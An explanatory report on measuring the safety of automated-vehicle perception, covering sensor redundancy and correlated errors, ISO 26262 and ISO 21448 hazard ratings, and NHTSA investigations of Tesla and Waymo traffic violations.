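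Testing perception on recorded images doesn't avoid the problem either. Gottschalk and colleagues start from one road death per 250 million kilometres in Germany in 2019. If one frame every 10 metres is enough, that distance takes 25 billion frames. They multiply this by 3 for statistical confidence, by 10 because people will probably expect automated cars to be at least ten times safer, and by 2 because perception errors can account for only part of the permitted risk. The result is 1.5 trillion frames in their best case and about 15,000 times as many in their worst. Labelling the frames in the best case would cost 1.16 trillion euros at their lowest estimate, a third of Germany's annual economic output.

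### Can several sensors shorten the test?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing parts of the sensing system separately. Three subsystems, built independently and using different technologies, each classify a situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority. The car therefore misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it.

Suppose that each subsystem has a probability of at most p of overlooking a danger in a given hour. If their errors are independent, any two fail together with a probability of at most p². There are three possible pairs, so the majority fails with a probability of at most 3p². The same limit applies to false alarms, which brings the total to 6p². Full independence isn't necessary, as long as two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would:

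probability of a safety-critical error ≤ 6cp²

If c is 1 and the target is one error in a billion hours, each subsystem can make one error of each kind in about 77,000 hours. The researchers conclude that testing each subsystem on roughly 100,000 hours of data would be enough, instead of testing the whole system for a billion hours. Multiplying the 77,000 hours by 3 for 95% confidence gives about 230,000 hours.

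The researchers base their case for near-independence on how the sensors work. Radar copes well with bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect it to make a camera miss objects and lidar report ghosts. Because they count misses and ghosts separately, these errors wouldn't add up to a majority. They also expect the ghosts to make the car drive slowly in fog, which would make sudden braking less dangerous.

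This is plausible for some pairs of sensors, but fog can also weaken lidar's signal, so lidar may miss objects in the same fog as the camera (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*). The paper also lists combined faults, such as fog together with a misaligned camera or lidar, and software faults that can affect every type of sensor, such as wrong timestamps.

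### One foggy hour in a thousand

A shared natural perturbation can defeat the argument even if each subsystem passes its own test. Suppose each of the three overlooks a danger in one hour out of 100,000, but always in thick fog, which makes up 0.1% of driving time. Each then fails in one foggy hour out of 100. Even if the failures are independent within the fog, any two subsystems fail together in one foggy hour out of 10,000:

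| | Chance that two given subsystems fail in the same hour |
|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly over all driving | 1 in 10 billion |
| Errors only in fog | 1 in 10 million |

So c is 1,000 in this example. With three pairs, the system overlooks a danger up to three times in 10 million hours, or 300 times the target rate. Testing the subsystems separately wouldn't reveal this, because each one still makes only one error in 100,000 hours.

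Gottschalk and colleagues describe the same problem using the correlation ρ between the errors of two subsystems. The probability that both fail is approximately:

ρp + p²

In the fog example, the correlation ρ is only about 0.01, but the first term is 1,000 times the second. A correlation of 0.01 reduces the testing needed by a factor of only about 100, so verifying a target of one error in a billion hours would still take about 30 million hours. Measuring the correlation precisely enough also takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because engineers need to know how often two subsystems fail together, and joint failures are extremely rare in a good system.

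The researchers measured much higher correlations in simple image classifiers. For two networks that classified handwritten letters, the correlation between errors was 0.71 when they were trained on the same images and 0.58 when they were trained on different ones. Using a different network design made almost no difference. When five networks classified three-dimensional digits from different angles, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. Cameras, lidar and radar differ more from each other than these networks did, so these correlations don't apply to cars. But they show that training networks separately doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

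Only cameras can detect the colour of a traffic light, and low sun may impair all of them at once. Radar and lidar can still help prevent a collision by detecting crossing traffic, so a crash may require both a misread light and a failure to stop for the other vehicle. Rain weakens this second protection too, because the car needs more room to brake.

### Weighting robustness by how often inputs occur

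The accident model requires the classifier's error rate in actual use, but robustness tests only show whether some small alteration to a correctly classified input changes its label. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the error rate from such tests by weighting the result for each region of possible inputs by how often the classifier will encounter that region.

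They divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that everything in a cell should have the same true label. They then estimate the share of inputs in each cell that the classifier gets wrong and the probability that an input in real use falls into that cell. The overall error rate is:

sum over all cells of (probability of the cell × share of errors in the cell)

For example, suppose low sun affects 2% of approaches to red lights and makes the classifier return "green" in 1% of those. Low sun then causes two errors per 10,000 approaches. Suppose also that a single altered pixel always turns "red" into "green" but occurs on only one approach in a million. It causes 0.01 errors per 10,000 approaches. Low sun therefore causes 200 times as many errors as the altered pixel, even though the pixel looks worse in a robustness test.

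Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate was 0.30% when all cells counted equally and 0.49% when cells were weighted by how common their inputs were, because errors were concentrated in the common cells. For handwritten digits, weighting reduced the rate from 10.7% to 3.7%, though they could check only the 170,000 most common cells.

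The method is hard to apply to road images. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an image, and the true distribution of inputs is unknown. Training sets are often balanced so that the classifier learns rare cases, which makes them a poor guide to how often a car will meet each case. The researchers also assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, which may be reasonable for random noise but less so for changes in lighting. They treat successive inputs as independent, although successive video frames are not.

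The result is a rate of misclassification, not of accidents. Zhao and colleagues mention that for traffic lights, only misreading red as green would be safety-critical, and that their method can count such errors separately. Engineers could then multiply the rate of those errors by exposure, as long as both numbers come from the same conditions, such as low sun on wet roads.

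## What do safety standards and regulators count as the failure?

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, has its own way of combining exposure with severity. It requires engineers to rate what a fault could make the vehicle do, and in which situations.

### The three ratings in ISO 26262

The ratings apply to hazardous events, not to labels. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list three scales:

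- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (injuries that they may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Together they determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest development requirements at D. Events below level A are rated QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality procedures are enough. From S1 and C1 upwards, the standard's table matches the sum of the three numbers, where 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Some self-steering failures are rated D, and the loss of both rear lights is rated A.

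Suppose that a hardware fault makes a car misread traffic lights. Some illustrative ratings are:

| What the car does | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads red as green and enters a busy junction at 50 km/h, with no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Does the same with an attentive driver at the wheel | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Reads green as red and brakes hard with a lorry close behind | S2 | E3 | C2 | A |
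| Reads green as red and slows down gently | S1 | E4 | C1 | QM |
| Reads red as green but stops behind a queue | – | – | – | No hazardous event |

Misreading a red light as green can be rated level D, level C or not at all, depending on what the car does and who can intervene. A supplier therefore can't rate the error without knowing which vehicle will use the classifier. A brake failure that carried a driverless car into the same junction would also be rated level D, even if the classifier had read the light correctly.

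The level does not depend on how often the classifier makes the mistake, although that frequency is half of the accident-rate calculation. Under ISO 26262, the level determines how much care engineers must take to prevent the fault.

### Why systems that work as built needed another standard

A classifier that returns "green" for a red light in low sun may be working as designed. ISO 26262 covers the bit flips that Geissler and colleagues studied, because those are hardware faults, but not a network that performs poorly in glare. ISO 21448 covers that case, which it models in terms of triggering conditions and insufficiencies.

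It keeps the ratings for severity and controllability. If both are above zero, engineers have to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. (Abbaspour and colleagues give the condition once with "and" and once with "or". "And" makes more sense, because an event that can't injure anyone needs no further assessment.)

Their example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, drivers may let go when they still need to steer. The researchers rated this event S2 and C2, and QM overall. In the table of levels, S2 and C2 give QM only if exposure is E1 or E2, since E3 would bring the total to 7. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the event, however rare the situation is, so an engineer who took QM to mean "not safety-relevant" would have skipped a required step.

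The acceptance criterion may require that the system be no more dangerous than a competent human driver. Engineers then divide this criterion into measurable targets for different types of scenario. One target could be the highest tolerable rate of running red lights when the sun is low. A label change matters under that target if it contributes to the vehicle running a red light in those conditions.

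ISO 21448 also covers unforeseen situations. Abrecht and colleagues point to clauses that require engineers to show that the risk from these situations is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles on the road. A manufacturer that discovers a confusing new type of signal after launch therefore has to revise its risk estimate.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for components that contain an AI model. A PAS is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 complements the other two standards and applies particularly when a risk can be traced to the model's behaviour or performance. In the hands-off example, they trace the wrong judgement to a problem in how the network learned.

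Abrecht and colleagues report that their earlier work on "safety concerns", the sources of a network's weaknesses, influenced the specification. They now list 14 concerns in four groups: the open world in which the car drives, the data, the network itself and the way engineers evaluate it. One problem is that ordinary training gives every picture the same weight. How often a situation appears in the data can reflect exposure, but engineers have to add severity themselves, for example by giving dangerous cases more weight or including more of them.

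The same red light read as green can fall under any of the three standards:

| Standard | Possible cause of the wrong label |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A memory fault corrupts the network's calculations |
| ISO 21448 | The system works as designed but can't cope with low sun |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The training data contained too few red lights in low sun |

The causes in the last two rows can both apply to one incident, since the network may fail in low sun because it had too little training data. In every row, the harm comes from the car entering the junction.

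### Teslas and red lights

Regulators also start from what the vehicle does. On 7 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise it at all times. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the NHTSA document that opened the investigation, defines the problem as violations of traffic law, such as driving through red lights or on the wrong side of the road. It reports 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

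For red lights, NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report, plus six crash reports that Tesla had to file under a federal order. Four of the six crashes caused injuries. For cars that entered or tried to enter opposing lanes, it had 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports. A smaller group of cars went straight from a turning lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. The groups overlap because some complaints alleged several violations.

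At least some of the cars in the red-light incidents stopped completely before driving into the junction. The classifier may have labelled the light "red" and then wrongly changed the label to "green". But the software could also have followed the signal for another lane, or moved off despite a correct "red" label. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable cause. Tesla has since taken action there, but NHTSA did not say what the cause was.

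Some drivers blamed perception, alleging that the car failed to detect the signal or displayed the wrong colour. Carrier Management (2025) quotes a Houston driver who told NHTSA that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals". The investigation covers the violations whether or not these allegations are correct.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, defines the alleged defect as responding to signals, signs or lane markings in a way that may break traffic law, or failing to warn the driver adequately. By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. For each crash, it asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how the system classified the signal, whether that classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do and what it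 showed the driver.

That would be enough to separate a misread light from a bad decision, so the label is evidence about the cause, but the violation defines the defect. NHTSA also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened, which is close to ISO's controllability. It asked how many miles the cars had driven with FSD switched on, which would let it calculate a rate.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A preliminary evaluation is only the first step towards a possible recall, and no recall, upgrade of the case or closure of the case had been reported by early December 2026.

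Even in a separate case that is much closer to a test of natural perturbations, NHTSA is examining both whether FSD can detect reduced visibility and whether it can respond to it. That case began in October 2024 and has advanced to an engineering analysis. It involves nine crashes, one of them fatal.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has swung out the stop sign on its side. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a media report that one of its robotaxis had driven around such a bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) again describes the problem as traffic violations.

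Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The affected cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo had designed them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what others would do, the software could determine that a car was blocking the bus and should drive on. This explanation does not involve a misclassified bus.

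Waymo reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations. It finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, after which its cars no longer prioritized keeping clear of other vehicles over waiting for the school bus. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled this situation better than human drivers, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after the update.

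On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo completed the fix (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

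Despite the timing, the fix may have had some effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If 40% of the incidents had happened in the first two months and 60% in the next 12, the monthly number would have fallen by three quarters. But the behaviour continued after the fix, which was supposed to stop it.

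At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that there was no crash.

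This incident did involve a wrong label, but a human gave it. A count of the classifier's errors would therefore miss it, along with the incidents in the original recall. A count of illegal passes includes them all, though engineers still have to find each cause before they can fix it.

Other Waymo recalls show the same mixture of causes:

| Recall | What the cars did | Cause or circumstances given |
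|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped or began to stop, then drove past | Wrongly concluded that they were blocking a priority vehicle |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slowed down but did not stop | Had detected a lane that might be too flooded to cross |
| Construction zones, July 2026 | Drove in at speed | Gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both |

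The flood case, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), is a clear example of correct detection followed by an unsafe action. Only the construction-zone filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cites a failure of recognition, along with a failure of judgement. A better classifier might have prevented some of those incidents but would not have corrected the priorities that led to the others.

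### An officer at a green light

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed motorway lanes and the other over junctions where traffic is directed by hand, as Hogan describes. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to, and the recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

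Suppose that a car arrives at a green light while an officer holds up a hand to stop it. The classifier returns "green", which is correct, and the car drives on. Most of the tests find nothing wrong with the classifier:

- The label hasn't changed, and people looking at the lamp would give the same answer.
- The confusion cost is zero because the label matches the true one.
- Replacing the classifier's label with the true label would not change the planner's decision, since they are the same.

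The accident rate would include the error only if it led to a collision, whereas the behaviour test counts it immediately because the car disobeyed the officer.

Engineers could try to make label accuracy reflect this failure by having the software report whether the car may go, instead of the colour of the lamp. "Yes" would then be wrong here. But the answer would depend on the officer, the gesture, the car it was meant for and the light, which makes it closer to a judgement about the whole junction than to a label for one object. The software would also still need to report the colour, because the signal applies again as soon as the officer leaves.

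The car might fail to detect the officer, misinterpret the gesture, or interpret it correctly but give the green light priority. Only the first two are perception errors, and all three can happen even when the car reads the light correctly.

On ISO 26262's scales, driving into traffic that the officer has just released could have the same severity and controllability as running a red light, S3 and C3. But officers direct traffic at few junctions, so the exposure might be E2 instead of E4. The three ratings then add up to 8, or level B. This is lower than the level for running a red light only because the situation is rarer.

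The officer can also make a wrong label harmless. If the classifier reads a red light as green but the car obeys an officer who is holding back all traffic, the car correctly stays stopped.

### Should a violation count if nobody gets hurt?

These cases involve two standards. One counts unlawful or dangerous behaviour as a failure even if it causes no injury. The other measures expected harm, which weights the harm from each outcome by its probability.

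NHTSA acts on both traffic violations and actual harm. It opened the school-bus case without a collision, and in October 2026 it began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a case over a single crash that injured a child. A violation can start an investigation, but Carrier Management explains that NHTSA must believe the vehicles pose an unreasonable safety risk to seek a recall, so it still has to consider what harm the violation could lead to.

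The best argument for counting violations is that they appear long before there are enough injuries to measure. Waymo's 12 citations came without a collision, which sounds reassuring. But if each of 12 illegal passes had a 22% chance of hitting someone, there would still be a 5% chance that all 12 ended safely:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

Twelve safe passes are very weak evidence of how dangerous the next one will be. A regulator that waited for reliable injury figures would leave schoolchildren exposed to that danger while it collected the data.

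Other people also depend on the rule. A child may cross in front of a school bus because traffic is supposed to wait, and a van driver enters a junction because the crossing traffic has a red light. Outsiders can also check a violation more easily than an estimate of expected harm. A camera on the bus can show that a car passed the stop arm, while the estimate requires data and assumptions that often come from the manufacturer.

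The case for expected harm begins with the fact that violations differ enormously. Suppose that two invented cars each meet 100,000 red lights:

| Car | Red lights it runs | Chance of a collision each time | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, mostly creeping over the line at empty junctions | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Second, at full speed at busy junctions | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |

The first car commits ten times as many violations, but the second is expected to cause twice as many collisions, and its collisions would probably be worse. Engineers who only counted violations would fix the wrong car first.

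A car can also be dangerous without clearly breaking a traffic rule. Driving into a flooded lane may be legal, and the Tempe pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk. A standard that counted only violations could miss such cases, so the behaviour test has to include dangerous driving as well as illegal driving.

Regulators can also use expected harm to compare the car with whatever would replace it. In the January incident in Austin, one Waymo and five vehicles driven by people passed the school bus. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo's figure that its cars have "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". If a regulator grounded the fleet over a violation that rarely causes harm, and the passengers drove themselves instead, more people might get hurt.

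Waymo's good overall record is a good argument against grounding its fleet, but it doesn't make an avoidable danger acceptable. Once a fix exists, the relevant comparison is between Waymo's cars with and without it. Waymo recalled the cars despite its record. The risk it gave in the filing was also a matter of expected harm, because driving past a stopped bus may make a collision more likely than waiting would.

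California's decision on motorways combined the two standards by treating violations as evidence of future harm. Waymo's cars had driven into closed lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. Rivers reports that none caused a collision or an injury. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles still banned the cars from California's motorways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", because they kept entering construction zones where people were working.
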